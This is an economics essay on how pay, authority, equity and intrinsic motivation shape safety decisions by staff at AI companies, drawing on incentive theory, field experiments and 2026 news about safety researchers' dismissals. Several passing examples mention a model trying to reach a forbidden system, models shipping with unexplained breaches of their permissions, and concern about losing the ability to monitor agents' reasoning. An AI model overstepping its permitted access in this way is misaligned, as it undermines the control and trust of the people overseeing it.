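The board could keep the release decision for itself, though that might change less than the directors hope. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A board that can veto a release has formal authority. But if the directors know only what they read in a short summary, the people who wrote it have much of the real authority. Directors who overrule them without knowing more might make a worse decision.

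In the theory, leaders and a team each try to find out which of several plans is best, such as releasing on Monday or testing for four more weeks. The leaders learn the answer with probability L and the team with probability T, and each side can raise its own probability by working harder. Leaders who know the facts choose the plan they prefer. If only the team knows them, it proposes its own favourite and the leaders approve it. If neither side knows, nothing goes ahead. Let B be the value to the leaders of their favourite plan, and α the chance that the team has the same favourite. The leaders' gain is then:

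L·B + (1 − L)·T·α·B − the cost of finding out

Each side's effort discourages the other's. Leaders investigate less when they are likely to get a good plan anyway, and the team does less research when it expects the leaders to overrule it. In the table's example, each side values its favourite plan at 1. The effort of finding out reduces the team's payoff by T²/2. It reduces the leaders' payoff by L² normally and by 2·L² when they are overloaded with other decisions.

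| Chance that both prefer the same plan | Leaders' workload | Leaders decide | Team decides | Leaders' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Normal | 33% | 44% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | Overloaded | 14% | 73% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | Normal | 44% | 31% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | Overloaded | 21% | 62% | 0.25 |

When leaders and their team agree half the time, overloaded leaders lose control but end up slightly better off, because the team does so much more research. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations keep their leaders somewhat overloaded for this reason. When the two sides agree only a fifth of the time, overload leaves leaders worse off. An AI company's board and its launch team probably agree on most decisions, but they may disagree much more often about whether to delay a flagship release, which is when the board most needs time to examine the decision.

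Deadlines give the team even more real authority. When a plan will soon be obsolete, the leaders gain less by investigating it, so they are more likely to approve it unchecked. A veto can also lead the team to tell the board less. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ widely from the leaders' is better off withholding information that would help them investigate, because they might use it to overrule him. A team that trusts the board to respond sensibly to a delay has more reason to hand over the full logs.

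Pay also affects real authority. Aghion and Tirole find that rewarding the team for the leaders' preferred result makes the team more likely to propose a plan and gives the leaders less reason to check it. So a board that introduces a safety bonus might check the tests less closely, which would be unwise if staff can game the score.

The size of the reward also matters, because a bonus well below what a manager gains from a release could leave her decision unchanged. Suppose a launch manager expects releasing on Monday to be worth $300,000 to her in promotion and reputation. If the company offers her $100,000 for choosing the plan that the board would prefer, she will research the options harder, but she will still recommend Monday whenever that is a different plan. Her recommendation changes only when the bonus reaches about $300,000.

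The theory that close supervision can discourage people from looking for the right answer applies to decisions where nobody knows that answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole note that where everyone already knows what misconduct looks like, more checking improves behaviour. A board that checks whether the team ran all 200 tests therefore needn't worry about stifling initiative.

The basic version also assumes that leaders can expect to gain from an unchecked plan. If an unchecked release could do great harm, they would do better to refuse it until the team supplied evidence ruling out the worst outcomes. This only works with evidence the board can verify, such as complete logs, because a reassuring summary is easy to write.

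### When a manager's judgement improves on a formula

A company might pay strictly by formula to keep managers from undoing a bonus, but it would then lose their judgment about things the formula misses. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how Sears paid mechanics in its car repair shops based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992 after California officials prepared to close the shops. A supervisor who had inspected the cars could have refused to reward those repairs.

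Many companies therefore add a subjective bonus, which depends on someone's judgement of the work. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment famous for its piece rates, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Investment banks could measure a trader's contribution daily but still decided much of the trader's pay by judgement.

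Baker and colleagues explain the benefit with a number, μ, which is how far a unit of effort moves the measured score on a given day. Suppose every unit of the engineer's safety effort is worth 1 to the company. On days when she works on faults that the test covers, μ is 1.8. On days when she works on faults that it misses, μ is 0.2. If both kinds of day are equally common, the average is 1 and the variance is 0.64. The best bonus rate that a fixed formula can offer is:

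1/(1 + variance of μ) = 1/1.64, or about 0.61

She then puts in 1.1 times the ideal effort on the first kind of day but only 0.12 times on the second, so she hardly looks for faults outside the test. A manager who knows what she worked on can pay less for each point on the first kind of day and more on the second. In principle, dividing the reward by μ would give her the right incentive on both kinds of day.

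An engineer who is promised a discretionary bonus has to trust her manager to pay it. A court can enforce a formula but not a promise to reward good judgement, so the company's only reason to keep that promise is that it wants to be trusted next year. Suppose discretionary bonuses make an engineer worth $30,000 a year more to the company than formula pay alone would. At a discount rate of 10%, that advantage is worth $300,000 today, so the company has no reason to break a promise of less than that. If it expects the industry to change so quickly that it discounts the future at 50%, the limit falls to $60,000. Engineers may therefore find it harder to believe a company's promises to reward careful work when it is racing its rivals.

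A better pay formula can reduce the discretionary bonus a company can credibly promise. If a new test measures safety so well that discretionary bonuses add only $3,000 a year in value, the largest credible promise at a 10% discount rate falls to $30,000, because the company would lose little by returning to formula pay alone. However, the published version, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994), shows that formula pay and subjective pay may each be unprofitable alone but profitable together. In that case, a better test can support larger discretionary bonuses by making the employment relationship more valuable.

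Most of this argument is based on the assumption that the company and the person who judges the work want the same thing. Baker and colleagues discuss biased supervisors only at the end, as a possible extension, but an AI company would have to deal with them first. The manager who can see that a team reran a test until the model passed might also want to launch the model soon.

According to *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026), a company that can measure profits better than its impact on society may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do. The company can then pay strongly for profits without drawing all the manager's effort away from the other goal. In the worked example, someone whose private concern for safety is 1 instead of 0.6 would put effort of 0.67 into each task at a speed reward of 1, with no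 safety bonus. This matches the result of the 0.4 bonus without requiring a measure of safety. However, the company has to recognise such people, and any ambitious candidate can claim to care about safety.

### When supervisors decide whether a bonus works

The best experiment on this question studied government purchasing. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports a trial run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Government monitors normally had to approve the officers' purchases. The researchers randomly gave some officers more authority to buy without approval, offered others performance pay for getting good value, and gave a third group both.

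More authority alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The gain was larger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, which Bandiera and colleagues treat as a sign that a monitor's interests differed from the government's. Performance pay had little effect overall, but it worked for officers whose monitors approved purchases promptly. Officers who found a cheap supplier could do little in response to a bonus if someone else delayed the purchase.

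An engineer who needs approval for more computing time is in much the same position. If the person who allocates it doesn't get to her request until Tuesday, a bonus for investigating the three odd runs before Monday's release won't help her. The experiment supports giving engineers more authority over their own safety work, such as a fixed allowance of computing time that launch managers can't take away.

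The Punjab study is much weaker support for giving launch teams more authority over releases. The researchers could compare the prices of similar goods, so they would have noticed if officers had used their freedom badly. An AI company would find it much harder to notice a careless release decision. The monitors often caused the problem in Punjab, but at an AI company the team below them could just as easily be the cause.

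Evidence from Nigeria's civil service suggests something similar but is less reliable. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined a survey of management practices with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects, 38% of which were never started. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. According to the paper's 2013 version, completion rates were 14% lower where incentives and monitoring were one standard deviation stronger, roughly the difference between an average organisation and one in the top sixth.

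Rasul and Rogger think this happened partly because officials had several tasks and the incentives rewarded the wrong ones. They also blame subjective evaluations, which gave officials room to respond in unhelpful ways, perhaps by working on whatever pleased the boss. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument for discretionary bonuses.

But the study found only a correlation. Ministers might monitor some organisations more closely because they already perform badly. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found the same pattern across 3,600 projects in Ghana. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the second study is also correlational and doesn't establish the cause.

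### Larger awards and tougher reviews at Microsoft

In November 2026, Microsoft made more depend on managers' ratings in Azure, its cloud computing division. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model* reports that employees with the highest ratings will get additional stock, and those who fall below expectations will have formal discussions with their managers. In a memo quoted in Business Today's *Top performers to get bigger stock awards as AI competition intensifies*, the division's head, Arun Ulagaratchagan, told staff that meeting the new standard means "demonstrating a meaningful step-change in impact".

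It is unclear whether security counts as impact in these reviews, because neither article mentions it and the company's comments concern rewards for strong performers and clear, timely feedback. Microsoft ties part of its senior executives' pay to security, but the effect on an Azure engineer depends on how her manager rates a month she spent preventing a breach.

Larger awards strengthen the incentive to do whatever managers already favour. Suppose the stock award for a top rating rises from $50,000 to $150,000, and asking to delay a launch lowers an engineer's chance of that rating by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of asking rises from $5,000 to $15,000. If managers instead raise the ratings of people who find serious faults, the larger award triples the expected financial reward for finding them.

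A low rating may also make staff worry about their jobs, not just their stock. Microsoft has cut tens of thousands of jobs in recent years and is offering voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees. Someone who fears losing her job will probably care more about her manager's opinion of her than about a modest safety bonus.

### What staff may expect after OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the incident. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

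Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. He believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property, and the three fired researchers say in a joint letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

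Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She says OpenAI gave her access to it for recruiting and that its IT staff did not remove that access when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI denies it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its rules on handling information. In a public statement on 9 October, it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered, and said it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes (full text in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It has not published the details, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

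The fired OpenAI safety researchers say they followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI says they broke clear policies. Both accounts could be partly true if managers had tolerated practices that the written rules did not allow. Staff in that position can't tell from the rules alone what will get them into trouble.

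The dismissals can affect their colleagues even if those colleagues don't know who is right. Suppose the earlier engineer, who has $1.66 million in unvested shares, would earn a $40,000 safety bonus for reporting a serious fault to an outside evaluator. If she thinks reporting it would raise her chance of dismissal by more than 2.4 percentage points, she expects to lose more in shares than she gains from the bonus.

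Three dismissals among roughly 4,000 staff is a rate of less than one in a thousand. But if only 60 people did comparable safety work, the rate is one in 20, which would put an engineer's expected loss at $83,000. An engineer who believes OpenAI might see no added risk in reporting faults, as long as she follows its rules on information. One who finds the two accounts equally likely might put the added risk at 2.5 percentage points and her expected loss at $41,500, slightly more than the bonus.

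It is hard to know what OpenAI's staff believe. In the letter, the three researchers say that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in the dispute, and frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm or contradict their claim in public. Open criticism was possible, at least before the dismissals. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* records that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and glad that he could say so. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the November agreement with METR makes that less likely.

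In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the institute LawAI, as explaining that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise matters inside their company, but not those who take information to private outsiders. An engineer who tells METR about the three odd runs therefore depends mostly on her employer's goodwill, much like someone who expects a discretionary bonus.

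KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes Wang's warning that people who raise concerns "could be next, without being told why". If staff share that fear, making up for it with higher pay is expensive. The company would have to offer this engineer $166,000 to offset a 10-point rise in the perceived chance of dismissal. It could probably do more for much less money by stating in writing what staff may share with evaluators and having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal of a person who recently reported a fault.

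## How staff's own views on safety change the effect of pay

In the worked example, the engineer has a private concern for safety, m, which has so far stayed fixed at 0.6. Economists call this intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task well, without payment, for its own sake or for its effect on others. It can change what a safety bonus achieves. People who already care need less pay to do safety work, but paying them may make them care less, which is called crowding out. Pay also influences who joins a company and who leaves. And many AI developers have become so rich through their shares that a bonus may hardly matter to them.

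### Paying people who already care

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* models an employer who hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort e is the probability of success, and it lowers her payoff by e²/2. She earns a bonus b if the project succeeds and also values success itself at θ, so she chooses effort b + θ. A motivated worker therefore still exerts effort θ when there is no bonus.

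If success is worth π to the employer, it keeps π − b each time. Its expected gain, before it pays her fixed wage, is (π − b)·(b + θ), which is largest when:

b = (π − θ)/2

The best bonus is zero if a developer cares about success at least as much as her employer does. The table shows the result when π is 0.5 and she has no attractive offers elsewhere.

| Worker's own concern (θ) | Best bonus | Effort |
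| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The most motivated worker gets the smallest bonus and works hardest. Besley and Ghatak point out that organisations that pay larger bonuses can therefore get less effort from their staff, even though a larger bonus would make any given person work harder. Someone who compared AI companies might find the least careful engineers at the company with the largest safety bonus, and wrongly conclude that the bonus made them less careful.

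Outside offers change this result. An employer that has to compete for a worker pays her a bonus of √(2·(u − w)) − θ, where u is what she could get elsewhere, w is her fixed wage and θ is her concern for safety. When u − w is 0.18, the square root is 0.6, so a worker with a concern of 0.4 needs a bonus of 0.2 and one with a concern of 0.2 needs 0.4. More concerned workers still accept smaller bonuses, but the employer has to pay all workers more as rivals raise their offers.

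Some evidence from US hospitals fits this. Besley and Ghatak cite studies finding that for-profit hospitals used performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofit ones did. As competition from managed care grew, nonprofit hospitals linked their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. AI companies compete for staff mostly with shares, so a better offer from a rival is unlikely to make an engineer's pay depend more on safety.

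An employer can also raise motivation by changing the project. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the company and 0.3 to the engineer when the project matches their own ideal, and each loses half the squared distance between the project and that ideal. If their ideals are 0.6 apart and the company chooses its own ideal project, the best bonus is 0.24 and her effort is 0.36. If they meet halfway, the bonus falls to 0.15 and her effort rises to 0.41. At an AI company, meeting halfway might mean two extra weeks of testing when one side wants none and the other wants four.

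Besley and Ghatak warn that people lose motivation when someone imposes a different mission on them, and suggest that a board of trustees can guard against this. An AI company that recruited people by promising caution and then rushed its releases could lose much of the care it had counted on staff to take without extra pay.

### What a bonus tells the person who gets it

Besley and Ghatak treat the worker's concern as given, but a bonus might change it. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) consider an employer who knows something the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant a task is or how likely the worker is to do it well. A generous bonus can make her suspect that the task is unpleasant or that the employer doubts her ability. The bonus may make her work harder while it lasts, but she will be less willing to do similar work later without one.

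An engineer who has tested models for years might learn from her board's bonus plan what the board thinks of her, though she probably won't learn much about the task. If she has always investigated odd test runs, an offer of money for doing so could suggest that the directors think she wouldn't otherwise.

Another explanation is reputation. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole assume that people want others, and themselves, to think well of their motives. An engineer who asks for four more weeks of testing, even though doing so puts her at some disadvantage, looks sincere. If she would earn $40,000 by asking, her colleagues may wonder whether she wants the money and respect her less for the same request.

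In the worked example, the engineer's speed reward is 1 and the conflict between speed and safety work, k, is 0.5. The table shows how much the results depend on what happens to her private concern for safety.

| Safety bonus | Private concern (m) | Safety effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 0.2 | 0 |

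If the bonus of 0.4 lowers her concern from 0.6 to 0.2, her safety effort stays at 0.13 and the company gets no extra safety work for its money. A smaller fall in concern would only reduce the bonus's benefit. In the last two rows, she does less safety work than she would with no bonus. If any payment, however small, lowers her concern by 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 ends her safety work. She also does no safety work if her concern stays at 0.2 after the company withdraws a larger bonus.

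A bonus could also increase her concern for safety. Suppose she had assumed that her directors cared only about launch dates, and the new scheme convinces her that they take safety seriously. If her concern rises to 0.8, the same bonus of 0.4 brings her safety effort to 0.93. Her reaction probably depends on what else the company does. If the directors had just refused more testing time, she would find it hard to see the bonus as a sign of respect.

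### Evidence that payment can crowd out motivation

The best-known experiments on small payments are in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000). In one, 160 Israeli students answered 50 questions from an aptitude test. All received a fixed sum for taking part, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer. Students without the extra pay averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1, and those who earned one shekel averaged 34.7. Tripling the payment to three shekels made no difference.

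In the other experiment, 180 schoolchildren went door to door in pairs to collect donations for charity. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised collected an average of 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219. The researchers paid the commission themselves, so the children had no reason to worry that it would reduce what the charity got.

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), the same economists followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents ten shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for being late, or they may have learned that a small fine was the worst that would happen.

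If an AI company deducted $5,000 from an engineer's bonus whenever a model shipped with an unexplained breach of its permissions, she might come to see the deduction as the price of shipping on time, even though the company meant it to tell her not to ship such a model.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 psychology experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. In a typical experiment, people worked on an interesting puzzle, some for a reward, and the researchers then watched whether they carried on in their free time. Rewards for performing well reduced this free-time activity by 0.28 standard deviations and rewards for completing the task reduced it by 0.36, while praise increased it.

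These experiments measured what people did after the reward ended, so they are most relevant to a company that starts a safety bonus and later drops it. A similar loss of motivation might partly explain why recorded quality of care fell in Scotland after the payments to family doctors ended.

### Why crowding out is not a general rule

Most of those experiments used tasks that people already enjoyed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reviewed much of the same research in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* and found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks. Safety work includes both kinds of task. Many engineers would enjoy working out why a model tried to reach a forbidden system, but very few would enjoy reading the logs of the 197 runs in which nothing happened. A bonus for reading logs may therefore do little damage to motivation.

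Later work also suggests that money and motivation can work together. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 studies with more than 200,000 participants. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they could earn a reward. Motivation predicted the quality of their work better than rewards did, while rewards better predicted the quantity. But when rewards depended directly on performance, motivation mattered less, which is some sign of crowding out. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that paying an engineer would leave her own concern for safety intact.

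A large experiment did not reproduce the harm from tiny payments. In *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope had nearly 10,000 people online alternately press two keys for ten minutes. Participants who were paid nothing extra for their score averaged 1,521 points. A payment of one cent per 1,000 points raised the average to 1,883. But few people enjoy pressing keys, so the participants may have had little intrinsic motivation to lose.

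*No Margin, No Mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) studied about 1,200 hairdressers in Lusaka, Zambia, who agreed to sell condoms for an HIV prevention programme. They were randomly assigned to receive a small share of the price, a large share, no reward, or a star for each sale on a chart that customers could see. Hairdressers who received stars sold about twice as many packs as the others. Those who earned money sold no fewer than those who got no reward, so the payments did not appear to weaken their own motivation, but they didn't increase sales much either.

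On this evidence, a substantial safety bonus is unlikely to cancel itself out completely, as it does in the row where m falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Gneezy and Rustichini found the clearest harm from very small payments, while larger ones restored most or all of the lost effort, so a $200 reward for careful testing looks riskier than a $40,000 bonus. However, nobody has run such an experiment on engineers at an AI company, who may attach much more moral weight to their work than students do to an aptitude test.

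### Who joins when the pay changes

A bonus can also lower a team's average concern for safety without changing anyone's mind, if it attracts people who care less about it. Besley and Ghatak (2006), in *Sorting with Motivated Agents*, argue that incentive pay for teachers affects both how hard they work and which schools they choose.

Two field experiments with health workers reached different conclusions. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee, 2020) reports an experiment run with the Zambian government as it recruited for a new community health job in 48 districts. Recruitment posters emphasised career prospects in half of the districts and service to the community in the others. Everyone who took the job had the same pay and prospects, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied and who was hired.

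The career posters attracted applicants who were less concerned with helping others on average. But this was true only among the less talented applicants, whom the selection panels mostly turned down. The people the panels chose in those districts were more talented and just as concerned with helping others. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25% relative to the other districts.

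Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied a new health promoter job in Uganda. The job paid the same in every village, but the adverts quoted different figures from the range of likely earnings. High figures attracted more applicants and filled more vacancies. They also led people to think the job did less for the community, and put off those who most wanted to help. Such people tended to stay longest and perform best.

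The contrast may arise partly because some employers are better able to choose among applicants than others. Anthropic asks candidates an interview question about safety and revenue, so it might be able to offer high pay and still hire careful people, as the Zambian panels did, if it can tell which candidates are sincere.

A safety bonus can still help even when selection is unfavourable. Suppose a bonus of 0.4 leads half of a team to leave, and people whose concern is 0.2 replace colleagues whose concern is 0.6. Average safety effort is then (0.67 + 0.13)/2 = 0.40, compared with 0.13 for the original team without the bonus. The company would be worse off only if it later dropped the bonus and kept the new people.

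In practice, an AI company's shares probably have much more influence on who applies than a $40,000 bonus would.

### A bonus for someone who is already rich

Economists often assume that when a person's wealth doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to her. On that assumption, $40,000 is worth about a tenth as much to an engineer with $4 million as to one with $400,000. In the worked example, the value of the safety bonus to the engineer falls from 0.4 to 0.04 when she becomes ten times richer. If her reward for speed stays at 1, because it comes from prestige and the pleasure of shipping, her safety effort falls from 0.67 to 0.19.

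But if her reward for speed is a cash bonus, that shrinks too, from 1 to 0.1. She then stops working on the launch, and her safety effort is 0.64, almost all of it out of private concern. Wealth therefore makes an engineer's own views more important, whatever they are. She has less to lose financially by annoying a manager, resigning, or ignoring a safety bonus that she considers pointless.

Her unvested shares can still influence her, because a 1% fall in the share price costs her more dollars the more shares she holds.

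### What AI staff have signed, given up and paid for

Since private views matter this much, it would be useful to know how many developers worry about safety and how strongly. Most of the public evidence comes from people who chose to sign a letter, leave a job or make a political donation.

The letter Pacing the Frontier (2026) attracted the most people. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and by the next day the total was above 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early count of 1,134 signers, from a copy of the list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

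Around 10% of Anthropic's staff and perhaps 8% of OpenAI's had signed the letter by the day it came out. Because the count was taken so early, it is a poor guide to what the rest think. The signers also include recruiters and sales staff, who don't build or test models.

A signature is weak evidence of what someone would do in the week before a launch. The signers want the option to slow down together, and they acknowledge in the letter that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. An engineer could sign it and still want to release on schedule because a rival would otherwise release first. Signing also took little defiance, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Still, 267 people in the early count signed anonymously, so some may have worried about how an employer or the public would react.

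Jacob Coxon, who was on the list, later gave up his equity to resign from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He left in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of the equity would have vested. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably vested their stock.

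Coxon's departure shows that unvested equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving. Mills gives no value for the award, so we can't tell how large a sum Coxon would have turned down. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he may have been able to afford the loss more easily than most people. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. It's doubtful that a safety bonus would have persuaded him to stay.

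Other departures followed. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and argued that the industry needs a different culture as well as new rules. When people like him leave, the average concern about safety among the remaining staff may fall, even if the company doesn't change anyone's pay.

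People with similar fears can make opposite choices. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with twelve current and former laboratory staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and stays because he believes his work reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Counting resignations would therefore miss many worried people. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

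Donations roughly show how much some employees will spend to support their views. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. It found that 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate from New York who had championed safety rules for AI companies. At Anthropic, 45 employees gave him $254,000, and five gave a combined $2.2 million to a committee that supports candidates like him. Another Anthropic researcher gave $790,000 to a separate committee backing Bores, nearly 20 times the $40,000 safety bonus in the earlier example.

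OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is on the other side. He and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks, one of which opposed Bores. Some of his employees funded a group that works against that network. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, counts seven such employees, who gave more than $215,000 in total. Mission Local attributes $205,000 to two people. If both reports are right, the other five together gave about $10,000.

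OpenAI's staff can appear to oppose or favour regulation depending on whether their political donations are measured by value or by number. Brockman gave $12.5 million of the $12.6 million donated by OpenAI's employees, according to Transformer, an AI news site that tracks election spending, but most of the donations went to candidates who favour regulation. The donors are a tiny share of the staff, and Zhao Li, a political scientist quoted by Mission Local, describes them as a subset with strong opinions and money to give. Those who gave to candidates who favour regulation were also supporting laws that would bind every company, which is different from accepting a delay to their own company's launch.

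Journalists' interviews reach people who have not signed or donated, though interviewees also choose to take part. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of these insiders believe the companies can fix the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A bonus for better test results might appeal to the first group, but the second may see it as a reward for making a dangerous project look acceptable.

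### When staff think the bonus is a mistake

Someone can care a great deal about the world and still resist a safety bonus. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. An engineer who believes a careless rival will win if her company slows down may see speed as safer. Another may conclude that each month of delay does harm, because patients would benefit from a better model or because unreleased models have already helped to produce mathematical proofs.

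In the worked example, suppose she values a unit of speed at 0.8 for such reasons, on top of the 1 that the company pays. A safety bonus of 0.4 leaves her safety effort at 0.13, just as it did when her manager's promotions favoured speed. If instead she values speed only for the pay but thinks the required tests are worse than useless, so that m is −0.2, the safety bonus has to exceed 0.7 before she does any of them willingly.

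She may also object to the measure because she cares about safety. Suppose her bonus depends on finishing forty planned test sessions, but she thinks the three odd runs are a much better use of the week. This example ignores the launch and assumes the two kinds of safety work compete, with k at 0.5. Without a bonus, her concern of 0.6 leads her to put effort of 0.6 into the odd runs. A bonus of 0.8 for the planned sessions cuts that to 0.27 because she now spends most of her time on the sessions, and she may well resent being rewarded for doing so.

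More money would make this worse. If she is right about the odd runs, the company should pay her less for the sessions or let her count the investigation towards her bonus. Her managers can't rely on her judgment alone, because an engineer who wants to avoid dull work would raise the same objection. They could ask her to explain in advance what the sessions would miss, and have someone outside the launch team decide whether she may replace some sessions with the investigation.

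## Equity, deferred pay and clawback

An engineer at an AI company may have most of her wealth in company shares. A launch can raise the share price within days, but a hidden fault may take years to show up. The company can deal with this mismatch by paying cash instead of shares to the people who judge risk, or by holding back part of everyone's pay until it knows more about their work.

### What a shareholder gains from an early launch

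Suppose an employee holds $2 million in shares, and the company could launch a model early without further tests. There is a 95% chance that the launch raises the value of her shares by 20%, and a 5% chance that an accident makes them worthless. Her expected gain is:

0.95 × $400,000 − 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $280,000

This calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. If the accident would cost outsiders $1 billion, the early launch costs them $50 million on average. If it would cost them $100 billion, the average is $5 billion. She gains $280,000 in both cases, because her shares can't fall below zero. Launching early benefits her on average as long as the chance of an accident is below one in six.

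If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders together gain $14 billion on average. The launch then does more harm than good if an accident would cost other people more than $280 billion. The true threshold may be lower, since part of the rise in the share price could come from business the company takes from its rivals.

Options can make an early launch even more attractive. Someone with a new option to buy $2 million of shares at today's price makes $400,000 if the price rises by 20%, and has no existing profit to lose if it crashes. Older options with very low fixed prices, such as the $1.30 options Anthropic's chief financial officer received in 2024, behave almost like shares.

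The opposing argument is that shareholders lose from accidents too, and that employees have more reason to fear them than outside investors, who spread their money over many companies. Assume again that doubling a person's wealth halves the value to her of another dollar. With $500,000 in other savings, the employee would still favour the early launch, but with only $50,000 she would oppose it, because a 5% chance of losing almost everything outweighs the likely gain.

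The employee with $50,000 in savings could lose that caution once she sells some shares. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. If she sold a fifth of her shares this way, she would favour the early launch.

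Long vesting should also reward patience, but only if problems appear before people sell. Suppose her $2 million vests evenly over four years, she sells each part as soon as she can, and any accident comes to light at the end of the third year. By then, she has sold three-quarters of the shares at the higher price, so her expected gain from the early launch rises from $280,000 to $370,000.

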